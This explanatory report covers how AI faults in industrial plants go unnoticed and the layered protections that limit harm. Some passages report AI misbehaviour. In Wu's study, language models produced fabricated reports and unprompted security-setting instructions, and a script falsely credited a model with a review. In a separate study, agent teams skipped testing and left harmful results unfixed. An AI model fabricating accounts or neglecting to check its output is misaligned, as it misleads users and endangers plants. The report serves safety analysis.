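*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI advice helps operators deal with alarms. In the study, 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures, and another also had an AI system that detected the fault early and suggested how to recover. In two easier scenarios, the group with AI reacted and recovered faster and performed better overall. In the third, which set off a flood of alarms, the only significant difference was that the group with AI acknowledged more alarms.

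The AI therefore gave no clear benefit in the situation where operators probably needed it most. But with only 21 people in each of these two groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also didn't test how operators respond to wrong advice, so it cannot show how often they would have caught an error.

A small study of false displays is more encouraging. In *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant*, Adams, Murchison and Bruneau (2019) put two licensed operators in a full-scale control room simulator. In four scenarios the reactor was losing coolant while some displays falsely showed normal conditions. The operators' procedures and the plant's automatic safety systems kept the core cool every time. The operators noticed that some readings did not fit their actions, and joked after one scenario that "it could be a cyber-attack".

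One crew of two is too little evidence to tell how often operators would succeed, and these two also had other alarms and indicators to work from. Silent degradation may trigger no alarm to indicate which procedure the crew should open. Procedures can also mislead operators. *Biased decision making in realistic extra procedural nuclear control room scenarios* (2018) found that operators favoured evidence that fitted their existing explanation, and that the design of the procedures made this worse.

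### Losing the skill to notice

A technician who once judged bearings by sound and touch may lose that skill after years of relying on a screen. The concern is well established in medicine. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* warns that people who repeatedly accept recommendations can slip from reasoning actively into passively confirming what they are given. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* reports that people put less effort into finding another explanation when a language model gives them a fluent answer.

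These are arguments about surgeons, not measurements of plant staff. In the formaldehyde experiment, people with AI support opened fewer procedures in the easiest scenario, which saved time but gave them less practice in finding the answer themselves. One session is too short to show a loss of skill. A better test would remove the AI after months of use and compare the operators' performance with their performance before they had it.

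### Twenty-two silent failures in one AI system

The strongest recent evidence that people catch faults automated checks miss comes from outside industry. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) studied a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs, used language models from eight providers and sent its results to one user. The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 checks on its configuration and behaviour. Between April and June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed while the automated indicators showed no fault.

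| Kind of failure | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirk of the operating system | 1 | A command missing from the Mac made a working tool appear unavailable |
| Wrong design assumption | 4 | Software looked for a file in the wrong places and ran without its filter for five days |
| Error hidden or stripped of its cause | 5 | An exhausted usage quota appeared only as "502: Bad Gateway" |
| False account | 4 | A data error became a report about a crisis |
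| Missed step or faulty diagnostic tool | 8 | Backups failed for 60 days |

Wu reports that silent periods lasted from 13 hours to 60 days, although the paper also describes a nine-hour outage. The 60-day case was the failed backup, so the range does not show how long hallucinations last.

The false accounts show how an ordinary software fault can become a believable statement. In one case, a malformed character caused a request to fail, and a language model received the error messages in place of news. The model wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models), and the system sent it out as a routine digest. In another, a model picked up an old system alert from the chat history and wrote instructions for the user to change the computer's security settings. A third model received a list of relevant research papers and wrote an announcement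 of a software release that had never happened.

Wu counts a fourth case, although no model wrote the false text in it. When a call to the model failed, a simple script filled a weekly review with leftover headings and recorded that the model had written it. The result looked plausible enough to go unnoticed for weeks.

A person reading the output found about 70 percent of the silent failures, for example by noticing that a digest seemed shallow or that a message had not arrived. Wu then set aside 30 minutes a week for this reading, which continued to find more than the automated checks did. An AI reviewer also found real faults, including a fabrication, but it had two bugs of its own and once hallucinated that a text had been cut short.

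Wu also found that the automated checks could not have fully caught any of the first 15 incidents in advance, though they could have given partial warning of two. Checks added afterwards would have blocked 13 of the 15 from recurring. This suggests that automated checks are good at stopping known faults from returning, while people are better at noticing new ones.

The study is limited to one personal assistant with an unusually attentive user. Wu and an AI model ran the system together and also classified its incidents. Failures that the tests caught were never silent, so the study was bound to find that tests caught almost no silent failures. It also cannot include failures that nobody has discovered.

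The result would apply in a plant only to some kinds of error. Operators would probably notice a report about a shutdown that never happened, because they know what their plant did yesterday. But they could read "tighten to 80 N·m" many times without suspecting that the manual gives 60.

### When AI agents do the checking

Replacing the human reader with a team of AI agents may weaken this check, because each agent may look only at its own part of the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no solution could do both.

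With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. The Mythos Preview teams tested the complete program less often, discovered harmful results less often and were less likely to try to fix them.

Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher on average. The gap fell to 4 points after the researchers adjusted statistically for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap.

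The evidence is weaker for other tasks. On a second software task, recommending news articles, the gap ranged from 3 to 17 points, and the same behaviours consistently explained part of it only with Opus 4.7. In tests on ten consulting proposals, the gap was clear with Opus 4.1 but smaller with most of the other models. All the agents were Claude models, and another Claude model labelled their behaviour after seeing how each sepsis run turned out. The goals also conflicted, so a lower safety score partly reflects a choice to save money.

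A utility could divide work similarly, though no one in this study ran a plant. If separate agents estimate bearing life, write the procedure and schedule the job, each could follow its instructions without any of them checking the final work order against the pump.

### Confirmed cases, demonstrations and predictions

Attackers have damaged industrial equipment and hidden the signs without needing to poison an AI model. Adams and colleagues describe how Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, took control of centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear facility and made the control room displays mimic normal operation.

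Attackers still reach the equipment that produces plant data. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) describes an August 19 advisory from CISA, the FBI and other US agencies. Attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens S7 controllers, and their tools could read and change the controllers' memory and programs. If such a controller scales the vibration signal from pump 12, an attacker with this access could falsify the reading before it reaches the historian. The agencies believe the attackers were mainly gathering information for later attacks, and the article mentions no poisoned AI models.

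The evidence on AI models themselves comes mostly from experiments and forecasts. For example, *Assessing Cybersecurity Risks in AI-Based Nuclear Power Plant Operator Support System* (Chae, Kim and Koo, 2024) assesses how someone might attack a diagnostic system that was still in development.

| Type of evidence | Example | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed industrial damage | Stuxnet | False displays can hide physical damage, even without AI |
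| Confirmed industrial intrusion | Attacks on Siemens controllers | Attackers can reach the source of plant data |
| Confirmed AI failure outside industry | Wu's personal assistant | A model can turn a software error into a believable false account |
| Demonstration | Poisoned detectors for a water-treatment testbed | Poisoning can work on recorded or simulated plant data |
| Prediction | Attacks on a nuclear diagnostic system | Researchers consider the attack possible |

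None of these is a confirmed case of a hallucination or poisoned data causing an AI model to damage a plant. They don't come from a systematic search of incident databases and accident reports, so such a case may still have occurred.

### Why a lack of known cases is weak evidence

A case becomes public only if someone notices the damage, traces it to the AI and publishes the finding. Suppose each of these steps happens 30 percent of the time when the previous one has. Only 2.7 percent of cases would then become public:

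0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

If 20 plants had suffered such harm, the chance that none of the cases was public would be 0.973²⁰, or about 58 percent. With 100 cases, it would be about 6 percent. Under these invented figures, finding no public cases would be evidence against very widespread harm but would do little to distinguish 20 cases from none.

There may also be few cases because AI has had few chances to cause harm in plants. Fung and colleagues write that operators do not commonly use AI to detect attacks on industrial control systems. Where plants do use AI, engineers may check its advice, and a separate safety system may stop a machine before a bad estimate causes damage. An absence of incidents at such plants would therefore be weak evidence about plants that rely on AI more.

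### Telling wear, drift, poisoning and hallucination apart

Suppose the bearing in pump 12 fails after 15 weeks, although the model predicted it would last 40. An investigator would struggle to identify the cause, because evidence for each possibility can be missing or misleading.

| Possible cause | Evidence to look for | Why it may not settle the question |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual wear | Damage on the bearing | A lack of grease looks the same whether the crew forgot it or followed a false interval |
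| Drift | A change in operating conditions or bearing type | A real change does not rule out tampering |
| Poisoning | Stored readings that differ from an independent copy | The attacker may have changed the reading before anyone copied it |
| Hallucination | An answer that no source document supports | Nobody may have saved the conversation, and the model may answer differently next time |

An incident can have more than one true explanation. Wu found that nearly every incident had a trigger that started it, an amplifier that spread it and a concealer that hid it. For pump 12, the trigger could be an assistant that invents a 4,000-hour grease interval. A technician who copies the interval into the maintenance schedule amplifies the error, and a detector that retrains on the rising vibration conceals it. The bearing did wear out, but if the report listed only "wear", the false interval would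 stay in place for the other pumps.

Investigators usually have good reason to suspect wear first. Suppose tampering causes one in 1,000 early bearing failures, and an odd pattern in the readings is 20 times as likely after tampering as after ordinary wear. Even when the pattern appears, the chance of tampering is only about 2 percent. But suspecting wear first can delay the discovery of a real attack. According to Control Global's *Why do cybersecurity organizations refuse to identify control system cyber incidents?*, the Iranians mistook the damage from Stuxnet for equipment trouble for more than a year.

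Diagnostic tools can mislead investigators too. In Wu's 60-day backup failure, the operators ruled out six explanations over several weeks. The computer's security settings had been blocking some of their diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the system recorded as normal. In a plant, an empty log of changes to the historian could mean either that nobody changed anything or that logging had failed.

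Evidence can also disappear while staff deal with the immediate problem. The nuclear operators in the study by Adams and colleagues said they stabilise the plant first and leave diagnosis to a separate team. This is the right priority, but a utility that retrains its model every week may have overwritten the version that gave the 40-week estimate before anyone asks for it. If the crew has also thrown away the bearing, the investigator can examine neither the part nor the model that produced the wrong estimate.

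## Limiting the harm from faults that go undetected

Detectors, document checks and alert technicians will still miss some faults or find them too late, but a plant can limit the damage. A switch that stops a pump at a dangerous pressure works the same way whether a hallucination, a poisoned record or a stuck valve raised the pressure. The utility needs to know which physical conditions it must never allow, but it doesn't need to know that the AI is wrong.

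### One wrong pump speed, layer by layer

Suppose an AI model recommends speeds for pump 12, which normally runs at 1,200 revolutions per minute (rpm) and delivers water at 4 bar. A scaling error in the flow data leads the model to recommend 1,800 rpm. Pressure in a centrifugal pump rises roughly with the square of the speed:

pressure = 4 × (1,800 / 1,200)² = 9 bar

The pipe can safely carry 8.5 bar. The utility has six layers of protection, with invented settings:

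| Layer | Setting | Effect on the 1,800 rpm recommendation | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | The model cannot write to the controller | The figure only appears on a screen | An operator types it in |
| Human approval | An operator must accept each change | The operator may reject it as unusually high | The operator trusts the model |
| Command limit | The controller accepts 900 to 1,500 rpm | The controller refuses it | An engineer raised the limit for a test and forgot to lower it |
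| Staged change | Speed rises by 100 rpm every ten minutes | Staff have half an hour to notice before the speed passes 1,500 | Nobody is watching |
| Fallback controller | Takes over at 6.5 bar | The pump returns to 1,200 rpm before it reaches 1,600 | The pressure sensor reads too low |
| Independent safety system | Its own sensor and switch cut the power at 8 bar | The pump stops at about 1,700 rpm | The switch has seized and nobody has tested it |

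If the operator approves the recommendation, the command limit stops it. This is the first layer that doesn't depend on a person recognising the error, which matters because people in some experiments followed wrong advice more than half the time.

Approval works better when operators know exactly what they are approving. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (2026), which is about automated defences against intruders, proposes a catalogue that gives each action a required approval, a maximum duration and a way to reverse it. "Run pump 12 at 1,300 rpm for 30 minutes, then return to 1,200" would fit such a catalogue, but "optimise pump speed" would not. The paper also proposes an independent shield that blocks unauthorised changes to safety systems. Without this shield, a faulty AI system with write access to the safety system might raise the 8 bar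 limit.

People can set the goals and limits in advance when commands come too quickly to approve one by one. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) calls this arrangement "human-in-command", and its oversight measures include operating limits that the AI cannot override.

The layers protect the pump well only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose the fallback controller fails to act one time in 10 and the safety system one time in 100. If these failures are independent, both layers fail together one time in 1,000. But if both use the same pressure sensor, and it reads too low one time in 100, they fail together about 11 times in 1,000. *GURU* (2026) notes a similar problem in nuclear control software, where a systematic fault affects every identical copy and the established defence is to use different designs. A second copy of the AI model would therefore make a poor safety system.

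### How a simple controller takes over

The fallback controller follows the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* traces to a 2001 paper by Sha. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no guarantee of safety, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. For pump 12, the AI model sets the speed until the monitor measures 6.5 bar, and then a fixed rule returns the pump to 1,200 rpm.

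According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the safe controller only has to keep the system safe or return it to safety. It does not have to perform as well as the AI. A simple rule that wastes some electricity is good enough for the few hours it may control the system, and engineers can test it far more thoroughly than a neural network.

The monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still prevent the accident. Suppose pump 12 fills a tank that overflows at 110 cm. The water rises by at most 2 cm a minute, and the safe controller needs 4 minutes to stop the flow:

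takeover level = 110 − 2 × 4 = 102 cm

If the engineers can only guarantee that the water rises by at most 5 cm a minute, the takeover level drops to 90 cm. The AI then loses another 12 cm of the tank, which it could have filled when electricity was cheap. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limitation for mobile robots, whose uncertified controller can act freely only within the region from which engineers have shown that the safe controller can recover. The researchers enlarge this region by calculating it for the current conditions and choosing among several safe controllers. Their system stayed safe when they injected faults.

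A safety filter, which corrects each command instead of replacing the controller, avoids the abrupt handover. But Jäger and colleagues note that filters can cause chattering, in which commands switch rapidly back and forth. Chattering could wear out valves in a plant.

The monitor depends on the accuracy of its level sensor. If the sensor reads 20 cm too low, the monitor wouldn't react until the real level reached 122 cm, but the tank overflows at 110 cm. A float switch at 105 cm, wired directly to the pump's power supply, would stop the pump without relying on that sensor, the network or any model.

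### A command within every limit

Suppose the model recommends 1,320 rpm, which is 10 percent too fast. The pressure rises to 4.84 bar, and none of the automatic layers reacts. An operator would probably approve the change, because the pump sometimes runs faster than this in summer.

In an idealised centrifugal pump, flow rises in proportion to speed and power rises with its cube. The pump therefore uses 33 percent more power but finishes the same work in 9 percent less time:

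energy for the same water = 1.1³ / 1.1 = 1.21

If the pump used 1,000 kilowatt-hours a day, it now uses 1,210. At €0.15 per kilowatt-hour, the error costs about €11,500 a year for one pump.

The bearing also wears out sooner. Under the standard formula, a ball bearing's life is inversely proportional to the cube of its load. If the load rises by 21 percent, as the pressure does, the bearing lasts 1/1.21³, or 56 percent, as long. A new bearing that should have lasted 200 weeks would last about 113, and the maintenance record would probably list the cause as wear.

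Tighter speed limits would prevent this only by ruling out speeds the utility needs in summer. A limit on results would work better. The utility could measure the electricity used per cubic metre of water and investigate any month when it is 10 percent or more above normal. That would catch the 21 percent rise, but a speed 1 percent too high would raise it by only about 2 percent, which could easily go unnoticed among ordinary changes in demand.

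Command limits also don't protect against advice to leave a machine alone. If the bearing model estimates 80 weeks instead of 40, there is no command for a controller to refuse. A maximum inspection interval would limit the harm. If the crew inspects every bearing at least every 30 weeks, whatever the model estimates, it has a chance to see the wear before the bearing fails. If the crew misses the wear, a vibration switch can stop the pump, and a standby pump can keep the water flowing.

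The false torque of 80 N·m bypasses the control system because the technician applies it with a wrench. The utility could have its work-order software take torque values from a table that engineers have checked against the manuals, and let the assistant write only the surrounding text.

### What the December 2025 guidance recommends

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) recommends many of these layers. Nine agencies from seven countries wrote this voluntary guidance. They advise operators to send data out of the OT network instead of giving AI systems lasting access to the network, to limit what AI can control without a human in the loop, and to make sure any process using AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control.

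The guidance lists ten risks, six of which bear directly on silent degradation:

| Risk | Effects the agencies list | Example from pump 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated data, models or software | Safety risks, lost availability, financial loss | An attacker relabels worn bearings as healthy |
| Poor data quality | Reduced safety and availability | A technician files a repair under the wrong pump |
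| Model drift | Lost productivity, reduced safety and availability | The utility changes its make of bearing |
| Alarm errors | Downtime, distracted operators, further human error | Operators start to ignore the vibration alarm |
| Dependence on AI | Missed safety information, lost manual skills | Nobody listens to the pump any more |
| Unreliable or invented outputs | Unsafe conditions, equipment damage, halted production | The assistant invents a torque value |

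Because of the last risk, the agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. This clearly rules out asking an assistant whether to bypass the pressure switch. It less clearly rules out asking for a grease interval, which looks like a routine maintenance question, though a wrong answer can cause a bearing to seize.

The agencies also give an example of how to monitor a predictive maintenance system that has read-only access to plant data. Statistical process control checks the predicted downtime for outliers, a dashboard tracks performance, and a timestamped log records every input and output. Staff also regularly test the system by attacking it. The outlier check would miss the wrong estimate of 80 weeks, which looks ordinary for a pump bearing. The log is more useful against silent faults, because an investigator can use it to review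 the model's inputs and outputs from months earlier. Elsewhere, they suggest training staff to check AI outputs against other sensors and their own senses, which could expose the wrong estimate.

Operators should also set thresholds for reverting to non-AI systems, for instance when the AI's outputs fall below performance or safety limits, but the agencies give no figures. An accuracy threshold would help little against silent degradation, because the utility might need years of outcomes to notice that accuracy had fallen. A threshold on a physical quantity, such as a pressure of 6.5 bar, works immediately but catches only errors that affect that quantity.

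The agencies advise operators to keep refining models with new plant data to reduce false alarms, but this could make a hidden fault worse. Such retraining is how the detector in the tank example learned to accept a 20 cm error. The agencies also recommend validating models in simulation before deployment, which helps only if the simulation does not depend on the same faulty readings. A frozen reference model would be a useful addition to these recommendations.

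In *AI creates new security risks for OT networks, warns NSA*, Dunn writes that the guidance does not address long-standing concerns about thin budgets for OT security. Dunn also quotes Maesschalck, who says the guidance gives engineers something concrete to cite when they resist rushed adoption. In Rowe's *Principles for AI use in OT*, Rob Demain, chief executive of the security company e2e-assure, praises the advice on read-only data but wants the agencies to discourage the use of AI on anything connected to OT. That would remove the risk of a bad AI command, but it would also remove detectors that can find real faults early.

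The missing figures are part of a wider problem. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI and the security of critical infrastructure, finds that principles such as monitoring and human oversight often do not become procedures that operators can carry out. "Revert to the fixed rule at 6.5 bar, and call the shift engineer" would be one such procedure, but each plant has to work out its own pressure figure.

### Restoring a known good state

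Once someone finds a fault, the utility has to restore the model, data and settings to a state that it knows was right. CISA and its partners advise operators to keep this known good state, so that they know when to restore from a backup. Restoring it is harder after silent degradation than after a sudden failure, because nobody knows when the fault began.

Suppose false records entered the historian 26 weeks ago, and the utility keeps its last 12 weekly backups. All 12 would contain the false records. If the utility also kept one copy a month for two years, about 18 of those copies would date from before the fault. Restoring the most recent backup can do very little to correct an error that has grown slowly. In the tank example, going back one round would lower the detector's learned level only from 70 to 68 cm, when the right level is 50 cm.

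The backup has to include the historian's records as well as the model. If the utility restores last year's bearing model but leaves the false records in the historian, the next retraining brings the error back. The backup also has to include the document store, the assistant's instructions, the controller programs and the maintenance schedule.

An old copy of the model may be inaccurate too, since it may date from before the utility switched to another make of bearing. The utility could test the copy on bearings that the crew has opened and measured, although a test on ten bearings would reveal only a large error.

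Restoring software doesn't repair the equipment. If a hallucinated greasing interval has been in the schedule for a year, correcting it still leaves 200 pumps that have had only half the grease they needed. The crew has to inspect them, starting with the most critical.

This can take a long time. The SANS Institute (2025), which trains security staff, found that almost one in five industrial cyber incidents took more than a month to fix fully. The plant needs another way to operate in the meantime.

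### Whether the plant can run by hand

Few practitioners are confident that their plant could run by hand for long. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a SANS survey of 696 industrial security practitioners. Only 15 percent said their critical processes could fully sustain safe manual production for more than 48 hours without central control. Another 34 percent said they could partly do so, and 40 percent did not know.

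SANS asked about losing the central control system, so the 15 percent figure is not the share of plants that could manage without AI. A plant that loses only its AI can usually go back to conventional automation. For example, the fixed rule for pump 12 would keep working if the utility switched off the model. The survey applies more directly to the worst case, in which a fault has spread into controller programs and operating data, and staff no longer trust the automation.

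Restoring a facility could easily take longer than staff can run it by hand. In *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026), 27 percent of respondents thought they could restore their most critical facility within a day, and 25 percent expected to need two to seven days. These are estimates, and 16 percent of organisations had never formally tested their plans.

Senior security executives were much more confident in a separate SANS survey. Every one who answered expected production to continue if an attacker fully compromised the company's office systems, and 62 percent expected it to rely temporarily on manual controls. Hinton cautions that the two surveys asked different questions and that SANS does not report how many executives took part. Seven vendors sponsored the SANS survey, and several of them sell tools for monitoring industrial networks. The executives' drills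 also give some reason to doubt their confidence, since only 58 percent of programmes require plant managers and frontline operators to attend.

In 2023, the SANS Institute reported that 56 percent of organisations had documented and practised a plan for running in a reduced or manual way during a cyber incident. That earlier result looks better, but such a plan may not keep a plant running safely for two days, so the difference does not mean that plants have become less capable since then.

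A written plan can also remain in place after staff have lost the skills it relies on. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that a manual fallback counts as protection only if the organisation staffs it, keeps people competent to work without the AI, and practises it often enough. In the 2026 survey, 68 percent of respondents said that losing one or two key people would delay their response to an incident or put it at severe risk. A utility could test its own fallback by switching off the bearing model for a week each year and having technicians assess the pumps without it.

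The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* (November 2026) argues that the US government should make operational resilience a central aim of its AI security policy. It draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration.

### What EU law and safety standards require

The EU's AI Act goes further than voluntary guidance, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, which Article 15 requires to be suitably accurate, robust and secure. If such a system keeps learning after deployment, its developer must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs. This covers feedback loops, such as when an assistant retrieves its own wrong diagnoses. Where appropriate, developers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate training data.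 Honest typing errors fall outside this last requirement, but the Act has separate rules on data quality.

A July 2026 amendment postponed these duties:

| Industrial AI covered | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic and in critical digital infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products that need an outside assessment, such as some pressure equipment | 2 August 2028 |

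The Act's preamble lists systems that monitor water pressure as an example of a safety component. An AI system that watches for dangerous pressure at pump 12 could therefore be high-risk, while a model that only schedules bearing replacements probably would not be. Article 15 probably would not apply to the assistant that invents a grease interval either, even though its error could damage 200 pumps.

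Existing safety standards are hard to apply to AI. IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, grades safety functions by how rarely they fail when needed. For functions that seldom have to act, its second level allows between one failure in 100 demands and one in 1,000. To show by testing alone, with 95 percent confidence, that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, engineers would need about 3,000 tests without a failure:

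ln(20) / 0.001 ≈ 3,000

The test results would be valid only for the version tested and the conditions covered, so a model retrained every week would need new evidence every week. A pressure switch is much easier to assess because its design stays the same and engineers know how it tends to fail.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, offers guidance rather than requirements. CISA and its partners warn that international AI standards mostly suit office IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards of critical infrastructure. The US nuclear regulator expects physics-based models in safety-significant roles, according to *GURU*.

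### What protection costs

Safeguards take away some of the benefit of using AI. In the GridAnchor tests, a safety filter prevented every voltage violation but wasted far more renewable energy than an expert controller. Inspections, manual drills and false alarms from a fallback system also reduce the benefit.

CISA and its partners include a fictional business case for predictive maintenance on a generator, which aims to cut maintenance costs by 15 percent and downtime by 25 percent. The case does not give the cost of protection. Suppose the utility spends €1 million a year on maintenance and saves €150,000 of that with AI. A hidden fault would cost €500,000. Protective layers would cost €50,000 a year and reduce the damage from a fault to €100,000.

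| One hidden fault every | Average yearly benefit without the layers | Average yearly benefit with the layers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | €50,000 | €80,000 |
| 8 years | €87,500 | €87,500 |
| 20 years | €125,000 | €95,000 |

With these invented figures, the layers save more than they cost if a fault occurs more than once every eight years. No operator knows their plant's actual rate, because nobody counts undetected faults. The calculation also excludes injuries and interrupted water supplies, which would justify protection against much rarer faults.

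The layers also differ in cost. Many plants already have command limits and independent switches to guard against ordinary equipment failures, so keeping the AI from changing them may cost little. Keeping enough skilled staff to run the plant by hand for weeks costs far more, and makes the most sense where a shutdown would endanger people.

A utility can also decide not to use AI for a particular job. CISA and its partners advise operators to first consider whether an established method meets their needs. If opening every bearing twice a year would prevent nearly as many failures at a similar cost, the utility may be better off without the bearing model.
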